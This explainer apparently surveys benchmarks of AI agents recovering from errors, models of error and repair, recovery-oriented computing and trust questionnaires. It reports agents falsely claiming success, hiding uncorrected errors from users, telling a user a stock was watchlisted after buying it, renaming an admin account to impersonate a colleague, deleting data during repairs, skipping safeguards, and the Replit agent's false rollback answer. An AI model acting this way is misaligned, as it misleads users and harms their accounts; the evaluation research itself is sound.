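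| Help | All 12 models: corrected | All 12 models: complete recovery | GPT-6.1-sol: corrected | GPT-6.1-sol: complete recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 2% | 2% | 21% | 16% |
| Notified | 2% | 2% | 21% | 15% |
| Localized | 2% | 2% | 27% | 16% |
| Plan-assisted | 11% | 5% | 43% | 27% |

GPT-6.1-sol was the best model by a wide margin. It was not tested on AppWorld, where recovery was rarest, so its totals are not strictly comparable with those of the open-weight models. But this explains little of its lead, because even on τ²-bench and BFCL alone, the runner-up, Google's Gemma-4-31B, completed only 10 of 74 recoveries with a plan (14%).

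Most models barely improved when told that they had made an error, or even where it was. Hu and colleagues found that location helped more, with a bare warning producing only about a third of the improvement that agents made when they also knew where the error was. Their hint gave the step, the type of error and the application where it began, so it was closer to a diagnosis. They also tested stronger models, and GPT-6.1-sol did benefit from location in τ²-bench, where it corrected 24% of errors unaided and 37% with the location.

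The low totals partly reflect errors that nobody could fix. On the 37 τ²-bench and BFCL checkpoints with a demonstrated fix, GPT-6.1-sol completed 20 recoveries with a plan, or 54%. Six of the twelve models completed fewer than 10%. For 12 of the 57 errors with a demonstrated fix, no model ever made the correction, even in the supporting studies. A demonstrated fix doesn't guarantee that the whole task can still be completed, so 54% may understate GPT-6.1-sol's success rate on the tasks that could be.

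Ordinary task difficulty also lowers the scores. Dokme and colleagues checked this with ten open-weight models on 18 BFCL checkpoints. Of 180 runs per condition, the models passed 64 from a clean start, 3 after an error with no help, 27 after an error with a plan, and 83 after the researchers repaired the error. The models would have failed many runs anyway, but the error clearly made them fail most of the runs they could otherwise pass. The difference between 83 and 64 doesn't prove that models do better from a repaired state than from a clean one, because its confidence interval includes zero. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) reports a similar pattern for computer-use agents, which did better when researchers returned them to a correct earlier state than when researchers reset the environment.

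Even a repair that the researchers supplied was not safe. In 20 of those 180 runs the agent undid it at least once.

### Successes that leave the damage, and silence about it

In AppWorld, 40 of the 84 continuations that passed the original task check left the error uncorrected. Some of these ended with a duplicate payment still in place. In the supporting study, GPT-5.5 also passed tasks without correcting the error. On the τ²-bench checkpoints with a demonstrated fix, it passed the task in 36 of 54 unaided runs but didn't correct the error in any of them.

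Without a plan, most models also rarely told the user about the error. On those same checkpoints, GPT-6.1-sol disclosed it in 74% of runs, but no other model in the main study did so in more than 6%, even though two-thirds of these runs included a notice that there had been an error or a note of where it was. With a plan, which prompts the agent to tell the customer, six models disclosed the error in more than 60% of runs. However, gpt-oss-20b disclosed the error in 61% of its runs with a plan but corrected it in none of them.

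### Errors that nobody can undo

In one BFCL episode, a user asked the agent to add Zeta Corp's stock to a watchlist. The agent had no watchlist function at that point, so it placed an order to buy a share and told the user that the stock was on the watchlist. The trading system can mark an order as cancelled but cannot remove it from the record, so Dokme and colleagues count the error as impossible to correct.

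One study traced 30 BFCL episodes state by state to find when a fix stopped being possible. In nine, the erroneous action itself made a fix impossible, so only prevention could have helped. In 14, a fix was still available at the end of the episode. The other seven were unresolved.

This standard is demanding because the system must return to exactly the right state. Many users would probably accept a cancelled order with an honest explanation, but the standard doesn't count this as a correction. "Impossible" therefore means the agent can't restore the right state, but it may still be able to limit the harm.

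### How much weight the results can bear

The main study ran each model only once per checkpoint and level of help, so a difference of a few recoveries between two models means little. The supporting study used three runs each but covered only the 37 τ²-bench and BFCL checkpoints with a demonstrated fix. The 18 from τ²-bench come from just 14 telecom tasks.

The study also leaves out most of the strongest models. Its hosted models all come from OpenAI, so it has no results for Claude or Gemini, and it doesn't include GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.1-sol ran with low reasoning effort, and the researchers turned reasoning off for GPT-5.4-mini and the Qwen3 models. The 16% rate is therefore poor evidence of what the best agents can do today. The finding that an agent can pass a task and leave its error in place depends less on which models were tested.

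Of the 129 checkpoints, 102 were not reviewed individually and rely on the automatic screen and an AI scan. A Qwen model judged whether the agent had told the customer and achieved the customer's goal. Two of the researchers checked its 60 answers on ten conversations and agreed with all of them, which is reassuring, but the sample is small.

### Why another study found that half of errors get fixed

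*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher rate. Its dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,403 errors from 1,259 recorded runs of computer-use and web agents, and the agents resolved 725 of the errors (52%) without help. On desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 65.9% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 60.9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 45.6%. GPT-5, which did the web tasks, resolved 32.8%.

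Better models don't explain the difference. The GPT-5 runs date from August 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is older still, and all four models are well behind the current ones. The studies measured different things:

| Study | Errors included | What counts as recovery | Rate without help, by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | All errors found in a run, including wrong clicks and loops | The agent gets past the immediate problem | 33% to 66% |
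| Hu and colleagues | The unrepaired error behind a failed task | The whole task passes | 0.4% to 24% |
| Dokme and colleagues | A wrong change to data, usually by another model | Error corrected, nothing else damaged, task passed, any live user told | 0% to 16% |

In one ReInBench error, an agent searching for flights clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It typed "SEA" there, noticed the problem on the next step and reopened the airline's site three steps later. The screen showed the agent what had gone wrong, and the mistake had no lasting effect. Most recoveries were similarly quick, with a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks.

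An agent could recover without noticing its error. Duan and colleagues describe an agent that keeps switching between two product pages, although it already has the information it needs, and then picks the right product. This counts as recovery because the loop ended. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the annotators could not identify any point where the agent recognized its error.

Results also depend on how the errors are selected. Hu and colleagues used only errors from failed attempts that the agent had not undone. Every model therefore resumed from an error it had already failed to repair once, which excluded the easy cases. ReInBench includes those cases, so it better measures how often agents recover from everyday errors, while the other two studies better measure recovery from the harder errors that remain.

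Recovering from individual errors also didn't guarantee that an agent would finish the task. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, 18.0% of those in which they recovered from some and 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none. Agents probably recover more often and finish more often on easier tasks, so this comparison can't show how much recovery helped.

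### What agents do when a command fails

A recovery rate doesn't show what the agent tried. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) classified agents' responses to failed commands. Five models each attempted 51 tasks that required getting a published research paper's code to run on a new Linux machine. Success rates ranged from 7.8% for GPT-5.4-Mini to 51.0% for GPT-5.3-Codex.

The researchers used keyword rules to sort responses into five classes. *Inspect* means reading a log or file to see what went wrong. *Adapt* means changing the command before trying again. *Loop* means waiting or repeating the attempt. *Abort/Finish* means giving up or ending the run, and *Other* covers the rest.

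| Response to a failed command | In successful runs | In failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | 30.5% | 22.3% |
| Adapt | 22.5% | 14.1% |
| Loop | 41.0% | 56.9% |

Agents in successful runs more often looked for the cause or changed their approach. This doesn't prove that inspecting logs leads to success, because harder tasks may produce problems that can't be diagnosed from logs. The Loop class also includes commands that were still running when the agent's software stopped waiting, which inflates its count, especially for Gemini-3.1-Pro. Still, the classes can be more informative to a developer than a failure rate, since an agent that keeps repeating a command needs a different remedy from one that gives up.

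Many of the DeployBench failures were silent, with no error message to alert the agent. Of 181 failed runs, 102 ended because the agent decided to stop, and in 60 of those it reported success. In one of the 60, GPT-5.3-Codex reported success after testing only a small made-up example. The paper's real experiment then crashed because a required library was missing, which the agent's test was too weak to reveal.

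### When rankings hide the success rate

Some evaluations compare ways of recovering from an error, such as retrying a step or handing it to another agent. They may report *set agreement*, which is how often independent runs from the same checkpoint pick the same best action or the same tie for best. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* that set agreement can be identical whether recovery nearly always works or nearly always fails, so high agreement does not show that recovery is reliable.

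Suppose two recovery actions cost the same and succeed independently with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$. In each round, let $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ be 1 if the action succeeds and 0 if it fails. The evaluator records only which action has more successes so far, or that they are tied. Now define a second pair of actions by

$$Y_1' = 1 - Y_2, \qquad Y_2' = 1 - Y_1.$$

Their success probabilities are $1-p_2$ and $1-p_1$, so $(0.9, 0.8)$ becomes $(0.2, 0.1)$. But the difference between the two actions is unchanged:

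$$Y_1' - Y_2' = (1 - Y_2) - (1 - Y_1) = Y_1 - Y_2.$$

The same action is therefore ahead after every round, by the same amount, and ties happen at the same times. No statistic that uses only the winners can separate the two cases, however many rounds the evaluator runs. The probabilities for a single round show why:

| Result of one round | With (0.9, 0.8) | With (0.2, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first action succeeds | 0.18 | 0.18 |
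| Only the second action succeeds | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Both succeed | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Both fail | 0.02 | 0.72 |

The last two rows are both ties, and their probabilities add up to 0.74 in each case. Nearly all the ties are shared successes in the first case and shared failures in the second.

Xu and colleagues also found this problem in real data. They had three versions of GPT-5.6 try three recovery actions on each of 12 failed command-line tasks, eight times per action. When they compared single attempts, one version had 85.4% agreement, but the chosen actions succeeded only 1.4% of the time in separate runs. Every match was a tie in which all three actions had failed. More than half of the 864 attempts failed because the model didn't follow the test's protocol, so the success rate is not a fair estimate of the models' ability, but the results do show how a test can look stable when most attempts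 fail.

The average success rate across the two actions is enough to tell the cases apart, since it is 0.85 in the first example and 0.15 in the second. Xu and colleagues recommend publishing three figures alongside agreement: this average, the share of comparisons in which everything failed, and the success rate of the chosen action in separate runs. Evaluators already have the data for all three.

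### Wrong turns in conversation

A chatbot without tools can also fail to recover from an early wrong answer. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) tested this by splitting complete instructions into pieces and having a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message.

In one test example, the user asks how long it will take Jay to prepare for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour and needs 60. A model that answers at this point will probably say three hours. The user then adds that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes. Jay now gains only 12 an hour, so the model has to abandon its first answer and say five hours.

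The experiment covered 15 models, six kinds of task and more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Performance fell by an average of 39% when models received the instruction in pieces over several messages instead of all at once. When the researchers put all the pieces into one message, models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording was not the main cause of the drop.

Laban and Hayashi ran each conversation ten times to see whether the models had lost ability or consistency. The 90th percentile score, their measure of best-case performance, fell by 16%, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. The models could often still solve the problem, but they were much less consistent from one conversation to the next. Repeating the user's earlier messages helped only partly. GPT-4o scored 59.1% in the split conversations, 65.3% when every message repeated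 the earlier ones, and 93.0% with the original instruction.

Not all of this is failure to recover. Three hours is a reasonable answer before the user mentions melting, and it becomes an error only if the model keeps it afterward. The researchers found that models relied too heavily on their earlier answers, but also attributed the problem to long replies and neglect of the middle of the conversation.

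Later work suggests that models can overcome much of the problem. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models to respond to an instruction split across several messages as they would to the full instruction in one message. The models reached 92% to 100% of single-message performance. They write that frontier models still do worse when the instruction is split. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found the same effect in systems that look up documents before answering, although at least one model kept nearly all of its performance. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributed the drop to models drifting away from what the user meant, and recovered much of the loss by rewriting the user's messages to make the intent clear.

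Restarting a failed conversation isn't always the best way to recover it. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) compared restarting with methods that try to find and repair the error. In a test with a small Qwen model, restarting recovered 69 of 87 failed conversations within the allowed number of exchanges. The repair methods that checked earlier parts of the conversation recovered all 87.

### Why models miss their own errors

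A model may leave an error uncorrected because it doesn't know the right answer or because it doesn't go back to check. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by placing the same error in two positions. The statement that 1 + 1 is 3 appeared either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. A model that corrects the error only when it is in the user's message must know the right answer.

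Tsui calls the difference the *self-correction blind spot* and defines it as

$$B = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}.$$

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 20% of the time when the error is in the model's own reply, its blind spot $B$ is 75%. Across 14 open-weight models that don't reason at length before answering, $B$ averaged 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, which suggests that these models could correct the error but usually didn't start a correction without the prompt.

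Training data probably explains much of this. Tsui found that ordinary training examples rarely show anyone noticing and fixing a mistake, while examples for reasoning models often do. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and fine-tuning one small model on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76%. A theoretical follow-up, *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), proposes a formal explanation for why generating a word would make a model less able to detect that the word is wrong.

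The 64.5% figure comes from errors that the experimenter planted, so it isn't an estimate of how often models miss their own. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the models as the user's. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of these errors, so they could have caught at least that share in their own output. They may not have known the answer for the rest.

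The planted errors are also relevant to the objection to shared checkpoints. Models tended to leave these errors uncorrected when they appeared in the model's own turn, even though the models had not made them. Where an error appears may therefore matter as well as who made it, and an agent given another agent's history as its own may behave more naturally than the objection assumes.

Prompting an agent to reconsider is less likely to be enough, though. A single word often made a model redo its arithmetic, but most models in SecondChance did no better after being told explicitly that they had made a mistake. They still had to find out which record was wrong, work out how to restore it and finish the customer's task.

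## Does a recovery score add anything to a task score?

A recovery test takes much more work to build than an ordinary benchmark. It is worth building only if agents with the same task score can differ in how well they recover, and if that difference matters to the people who deploy the agents. A simple model shows how both can be true.

### Errors and repairs over 50 steps

Suppose a task has $n$ steps, each step goes wrong with probability $e$, and the agent repairs an error with probability $r$. A step ends badly only if it goes wrong and the agent doesn't repair it, which has probability $e(1-r)$. If the steps are independent, the probability that all $n$ end well is

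$$P = \bigl(1 - e(1-r)\bigr)^n .$$

An agent that gets 2% of its steps wrong makes one error on average in a 50-step task. If it never repairs an error, it succeeds 36% of the time ($0.98^{50}$). If it repairs half of its errors, it succeeds 61% of the time, and if it repairs 90%, it succeeds 90% of the time.

Better prevention can have the same effect. An agent that makes half as many errors and repairs none succeeds $0.99^{50}$ of the time, which is also 61%. The formula depends on $e$ and $r$ only through the product $e(1-r)$, so nobody can tell prevention from repair by looking at the task score. These three imaginary agents all score 61%:

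| Agent | Steps that go wrong | Errors repaired | Errors per task | Task success | Task success where repair is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0% | 0.5 | 61% | 61% |
| B | 2% | 50% | 1 | 61% | 36% |
| C | 10% | 90% | 5 | 61% | 0.5% |

The difference matters because benchmarks run in test environments, where a mistake is often easy to reverse. If a company moves these agents to a system where nobody can undo a mistake, agent A does as well as before and agent C almost never succeeds (last column). Agent C also makes ten times as many errors as agent A, and even a repaired error can waste a customer's time.

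### Where independence fails

The percentages are based on the assumption that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error or a repair at another. That assumption is often false in real runs.

One mistake can use up the rest of a run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent, logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting, and it never restored the account name. Under the model, those turns would be separate steps, each with its own chance of error and repair, but the agent never reconsidered the few bad decisions it had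 made early on.

The same researchers had Claude annotate 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it can't be used to estimate $r$. But it suggests that an agent that overlooks an error once may well keep overlooking it.

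Errors can also lead to more errors. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which earlier errors raised the error rate at later steps for models that don't reason before answering, although Qwen3 in thinking mode stayed fairly stable up to turn 100. Adding a second agent to check the work may help less than multiplying the agents' failure probabilities would suggest, because agents built on the same model tend to fail together, as Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) note in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*.

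A repair can itself do damage, which the formula does not count. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied agents that write blocks of code to operate shopping, payment and other apps. A block may add an item to a cart and create an address, then crash before it places the order. The agent sees an error, rewrites the block and runs it again, although the first two actions have already taken effect. The researchers replayed 200 such episodes and confirmed from the database that the code had taken partial effect in 145. In 30 of the 143 whose outcome they could determine, the agent then did something harmful. After weighting for how they had sampled the episodes, they estimate a harm rate of 24.6%, with a 95% interval from 15.6% to 34.4%.

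Two-thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated an action. In the others, the agent deleted a user's data or made a new mistake, such as ordering a product nobody had asked for. The harm remained at the end of the run in all 30 cases. These figures come mostly from the shopping app and from older models. Trofimov and Novikov also don't claim that the crash caused all the harm, since an agent can order the wrong product without a crash. But the figures are a reason to think that a failed repair can be worse than no repair.

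The formula underestimates success if errors cluster in hard tasks. Suppose half of the tasks have no unrepaired errors and the other half have a 2% rate per step. Average success is then 68%, but the formula gives 61% for the average error rate of 1%. If each error makes the next one more likely, a formula based on the error rate in early steps overestimates success. A task score still doesn't show whether a system prevented errors or repaired them, and some SecondChance runs passed with the error uncorrected.

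### Recovery-oriented computing

Computer engineers faced a similar ambiguity long before AI agents. They define a system's *availability* as the share of time it is working:

$$A = \frac{\text{MTTF}}{\text{MTTF} + \text{MTTR}},$$

where MTTF is the mean time to failure and MTTR is the mean time to repair. A server that runs for 1,000 hours between failures and takes 10 hours to repair has 99.0% availability. Doubling the time between failures raises this to 99.5%, and so does halving the repair time.

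Around 2001, researchers at Berkeley and Stanford argued that their field had put too much effort into preventing failures and too little into repairing them. They called their approach *recovery-oriented computing*. In *Recovery Oriented Computing*, Patterson, Brown and colleagues begin by criticizing a research agenda dominated by performance. They write that computers had become about 10,000 times faster since 1982 but still crashed constantly.

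*Embracing Failure* (Brown and Patterson, 2001) gives several reasons to treat failures as inevitable. Google's search cluster then had about 8,000 machines, and memory faults disabled about 1% of them a year, or more than one a week. Operators also make mistakes, which caused about half of all failures in several studies. Brown and Patterson wanted engineers to keep working on prevention and to use recovery for the failures that prevention misses. They warned that recovery code is hard to test and so is often buggy.

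*Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing* (Fox, 2002) explains why repair time deserves its own measurement. Disk makers at the time quoted a mean time to failure of 120 years, which almost no customer could verify. Repairs took hours or days, so customers could time them. The length of each outage also matters to users, apart from total downtime. In April 2002, eBay had a 280-minute outage. Weekly six-minute outages would have added up to about the same downtime in a year, but Fox doubted that those would have made the news.

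The argument about measurement applies well to agents, because testers can learn less about recovery from ordinary runs as agents make fewer errors. If an agent makes an error once in 1,000 steps, a tester needs about 100,000 steps to see 100 errors. With 100 saved checkpoints, the tester can observe 100 recovery attempts straight away.

Restarting works much better for servers than for agents. A restart returns a server to a state that engineers have tested thoroughly. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

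Researchers disagree about whether repair belongs in a reliability score for agents. Rabanser and colleagues leave availability and repair time out of their twelve metrics because these depend on the infrastructure that runs the agent. Pan and colleagues include recoverability among the properties to measure. The infrastructure argument makes sense for a crashed server, but whether an agent reverses its own mistaken refund depends at least partly on the agent.

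SecondChance counts the model calls used per complete recovery, including those in failed attempts, which is a rough equivalent of repair time. Dokme and colleagues report that, with a repair plan, GPT-6.1-sol used 21 calls per recovery and Gemma-4-31B used 27 on telecom and scripted tool-use errors that had a known fix. Qwen3-235B used 391 and Llama-3.3-70B used 415, because most of their attempts failed.

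### Long tasks already reward recovery

One objection to a separate recovery score is that finishing a long task always requires recovering from some errors. The nonprofit evaluator METR measures a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. An agent can repair its errors during the run, so the measure already includes recovery.

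METR's own analysis supports this. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability, adapting to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use. To see what had changed, they read 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, OpenAI's later reasoning model:

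| Reason for failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

The fall from 12 to 2 suggests that o1 was much less likely to get stuck on something that didn't work. But o1 gave up too early twice as often, which is also a failure to recover. The comparison is limited because o1 could do more of the tasks, so its failures came from harder ones. Still, the counts provide information about recovery that the horizon doesn't. o3, one of the strongest models when the paper appeared, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. By January 2026, METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein. Those two numbers don't show how much of the increase came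 from better recovery.

The step model shows why. Setting $P$ to one half and solving for the number of steps gives

$$n_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln\bigl(1 - e(1-r)\bigr)} \approx \frac{0.69}{e(1-r)} .$$

With a 2% error rate, the horizon is 34 steps if the agent repairs no errors, 69 if it repairs half and 346 if it repairs 90%. Recovery therefore helps a lot on long tasks. But cutting the error rate to a tenth has the same effect as repairing 90% of errors, so a longer horizon is no better than a higher task score for telling whether an agent makes fewer errors or repairs more of them.

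The horizon also provides a rough check on the independence assumption. If the number of steps grows in proportion to human working time, the model predicts that the 80% horizon is about 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter, as expected if some tasks are much harder than others of the same length. The fit can be better for a single AI model. *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites METR figures from March 2026 that give Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 50% horizon of 55 minutes and an 80% horizon of 20 minutes, a ratio of about 2.8.

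Long benchmarks may also reward some kinds of recovery more than others. Kwa and colleagues observed that agents still struggled where they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information. Many of an agent's own errors give no clear feedback, since the tool reports success. An agent that is good at reacting to error messages could have a long time horizon and still fail to notice that it had changed the wrong customer's account.

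### Will better models make recovery redundant?

Another objection is that capable enough models will hardly ever need to recover. Rabanser and colleagues consider a version of this objection for reliability in general. They accept that a perfectly accurate model would also be perfectly consistent, but answer that current agents are far from perfect and that researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve. Of two agents with the same accuracy, one may fail the same tasks every time while the other fails different tasks on each run. A developer can debug or block the tasks that always fail, but can't do much about failures that change from run to run.

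This answer works better for consistency than for recovery. In the group's own fault test, most agents scored close to the maximum, as we would expect if the objection were right. Harder faults, such as the lost payment confirmation that made agents charge customers twice, provide stronger evidence against the objection. The SecondChance results are mixed. GPT-6.1-sol recovered best, so recovery may improve with general capability. But with a repair plan, Gemma-4-31B completed more recoveries in each of the three environments than Llama-3.3-70B, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B, which are all larger. Size is only a rough guide to capability, and twelve models are too few to show how closely recovery is related to capability.

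In the step model, the objection holds only if tasks stay the same length. An agent that gets one step in 5,000 wrong succeeds on 99% of 50-step tasks without repairing anything, so recovery can add at most one percentage point. On 5,000-step tasks, the same agent averages one error per task, and it succeeds 37% of the time with no repair and 90% of the time if it repairs 90% of its errors. People have so far responded to better agents by giving them longer tasks, and recovery will keep affecting success rates as long as they continue to do so.

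### Errors that nobody can repair

Prevention matters more where an agent's actions are irreversible, as some were in SecondChance. To add this to the model, let $q$ be the share of errors that nobody can repair:

$$P = \bigl(1 - e(1 - (1-q)r)\bigr)^n .$$

A system that has a 2% chance of error at each of 50 steps and repairs 90% of its fixable errors completes 90% of tasks if every error is fixable. If a fifth of errors are irreversible, it completes 76%. Repairing every fixable error would raise that to 82%, while halving the error rate would raise it to 87%, so a developer in this position should work on prevention first.

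The harm errors cause can matter more than their number. An agent might repair 99 small mistakes and then wipe a database that has no backup. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide a rare disaster. A recovery rate is also an average, so the number and severity of irreversible errors need to be reported separately.

However, whether an action is reversible is partly a design choice. UndoBench has an intermediate category, *compensatable* actions, which the agent can't erase but can offset, for example by refunding a charge. Nine of the twelve workflows in the main study by Sah and colleagues are compensatable. Engineers can also make irreversible actions reversible. Fox describes a project that added an undo function to a mail server so that operators could reverse their mistakes. For agents, Trofimov and Novikov point to the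 older technique of holding back all the changes in a block of code until the whole block succeeds, though they haven't tested it. Changes like these make recovery skills useful where only prevention would have helped before.

### Easy errors and spoiled answers

An agent could raise its recovery score by making more errors that are easy to fix. Suppose it makes 100 serious errors in a test and repairs 20 of them, for a recovery rate of 20%. If it also makes 100 trivial errors and repairs them all, the rate rises to 60%, but 80 serious errors still remain. A developer who trains an agent to improve its recovery rate could produce this behavior by accident. Rabanser and colleagues warn more generally that optimizing for reliability scores can create a false sense of security.

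Shared checkpoints are a good defense because the agent can't add easy errors of its own to the count. The problem remains for rates measured on an agent's own runs, as in ReInBench, where slips such as clicking the wrong field count alongside serious mistakes. Evaluators can reduce the problem by publishing the number of errors per task and the number left unrepaired, both broken down by severity. In the example, total errors would double while unrepaired serious errors would stay at 80, so the higher recovery rate would not mislead readers.

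An agent can also spoil correct work while repairing errors. Suppose it gets 80 of 100 answers right, then reviews them all, fixing 10 of the 20 wrong answers but spoiling 12 of the 80 right ones. Its recovery rate is 50%, but its accuracy has fallen from 80% to 78%. *The Ineliminable Anchor* recommends recording spoiled answers as well as repaired ones. It also warns against using the answer key to decide when a model should stop revising, since a real user has no answer key. Testers can measure how often an agent "repairs" something that wasn't broken only if some checkpoints contain no error.

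*The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) found that agents that continue after a failure sometimes complete the task without a required safeguard, and a task score can miss this. A recovery score should therefore count the task as recovered only if the safeguards are still in place, and should give credit to an agent that stops and asks for help when it can't keep them.

### Which deployments need a separate score?

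The case for a recovery score is strongest when an agent takes many steps on records that people can restore and nobody checks each action, as when it updates customer accounts overnight. The agent will probably make some errors, most of them will be fixable, and the damage may spread before anyone looks. A check on whether it completed each request could miss a change to some other customer's account. Two agents with equal task scores could leave staff with very different amounts of repair work.

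A separate recovery score is less useful where a person reviews the output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy, and point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works autonomously. A programmer who reads every suggested change can reject a bad one, so the agent's ability to repair it matters less. This depends on the reviewer catching the errors and on the agent being unable to act before the review. The Replit agent was able to act before any review.

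For short tasks with a single answer, the task score is usually enough because there is little to repair. For payments or deletions that nobody can reverse, a buyer learns more from how often the agent makes serious errors and what the system stops it from doing than from a recovery score. Recovery still matters in a narrower sense, because an agent that reports a mistaken payment at once gives the bank a better chance of limiting the loss.

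Even in the right kind of deployment, a published recovery score may not carry over, because the UndoBench results showed that it depends on the servers as well as the model. A company should therefore test recovery on a copy of its own system, with errors like those its agents make. The results will be most useful when the candidates have similar task scores, because those scores then give the company little help in choosing.

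## Can a questionnaire measure how far users trust a system?

A tester can check the database to see whether an agent reversed a mistaken refund. Trust is an attitude and leaves no such record, so researchers usually ask people about it. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig et al., 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications measuring trust in AI use questionnaires. A questionnaire produces a score that looks as easy to compare as a benchmark score. Whether that score helps anyone choose a system depends on what the questions measure and how closely the answers match what people then do.

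### Willingness to be vulnerable

Most research on trust in AI builds on a theory about trust between people at work. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), Mayer, Davis and Schoorman define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. The person who trusts expects the other party to do something important for them, whether or not they can monitor or control that party.

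On this definition, trust is a willingness to take a risk, which is separate from actually taking it. An employee may cooperate with a colleague they distrust because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any betrayal. Trust also differs from predictability. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, employees can predict the punishment, but they are no more willing to bring bad news.

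In the model, trust depends partly on three beliefs about the other party. *Ability* is competence in the area concerned, *benevolence* is wanting to do the person good, and *integrity* is keeping to principles the person accepts. A user can rate a system high on one and low on another. The Replit agent built Jason Lemkin a prototype in a few hours, which is evidence of ability, but its false answer about the rollback would lower most users' view of its integrity. People also differ in their *propensity to trust*, a general readiness that they bring to any new relationship. Whether people act on their trust depends on how much risk they see in the situation, so even a perfect measure of trust would not fully predict behavior.

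Mayer and colleagues limited their definition to parties that seem to act with a will of their own, which doesn't describe machines well. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) adapted the theory to machines. It defines trust as an attitude, in the same sense as in the Replit case, but adds that the person must be vulnerable. Its counterparts to the three beliefs are performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why someone built it).

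Lee and See were more interested in whether trust is *calibrated*, meaning that it matches the system's trustworthiness, than in raising it. In their terms, people *misuse* automation when they rely on it inappropriately and *disuse* it when they reject what it can do. These terms roughly correspond to overreliance and underreliance. A trust score alone can't show calibration, because the same high score is appropriate for a good system and dangerous for a bad one.

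### Twelve statements

The most common questionnaire in research on trust in AI dates from 2000, when Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published a scale for automation in general. They based it on words that people associate with trust, which they grouped statistically. People rate its twelve statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five are negative, such as "I am wary of the system", and seven are positive, such as "The system is dependable".

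Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension, because ratings of the two were almost perfectly opposed in their data, with correlations of about −0.95. On that view, a researcher can reverse the negative answers and average all twelve. If $x_i$ is the answer to statement $i$ and the first five statements are the negative ones, the single score is

$$T = \frac{1}{12}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{5}(8-x_i) + \sum_{i=6}^{12}x_i\right).$$

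Researchers then check whether the answers hang together. The usual statistic is *Cronbach's alpha*, which in its standardized form is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar r}{1+(k-1)\bar r}$$

for $k$ statements with an average correlation of $\bar r$. Scharowski and colleagues found an alpha of 0.94 for the seven positive statements, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.69. Most researchers would call that excellent.

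A high alpha shows that the statements measure something consistently, but not that they measure trust. Repeating nearly the same question also raises alpha. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, complain that the scale's first four statements seem to mean the same thing. They also question what it means for a machine to have "integrity", and they see no use for the statement about familiarity in experiments where the researcher already knows how experienced each participant is.

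### One score or two?

For years, researchers used the Jian scale to measure trust in AI without thoroughly checking that it worked for this purpose. Many also changed the wording, for example by replacing "the system" with "the AI". Scharowski and colleagues checked the scale in a preregistered experiment, meaning they published their hypotheses and methods before collecting data.

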